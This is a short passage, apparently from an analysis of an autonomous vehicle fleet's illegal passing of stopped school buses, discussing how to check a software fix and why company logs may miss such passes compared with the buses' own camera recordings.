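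The data should not take long to collect. If each of the 2,895 vehicles met one stopped school bus every school day, the fleet would log 30,000 encounters in eleven school days, enough to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 if there were no illegal passes. But the company's logs may miss some passes. In the January case, the remote assistant had told the car that the bus had no active signals, so a search of the logs for passes of buses with active signals could have missed it. A check on the fix needs recordings like those from the bus's own cameras, some of which record vehicles passing the stop arms, because they do not depend on how the car classified the bus's signals.
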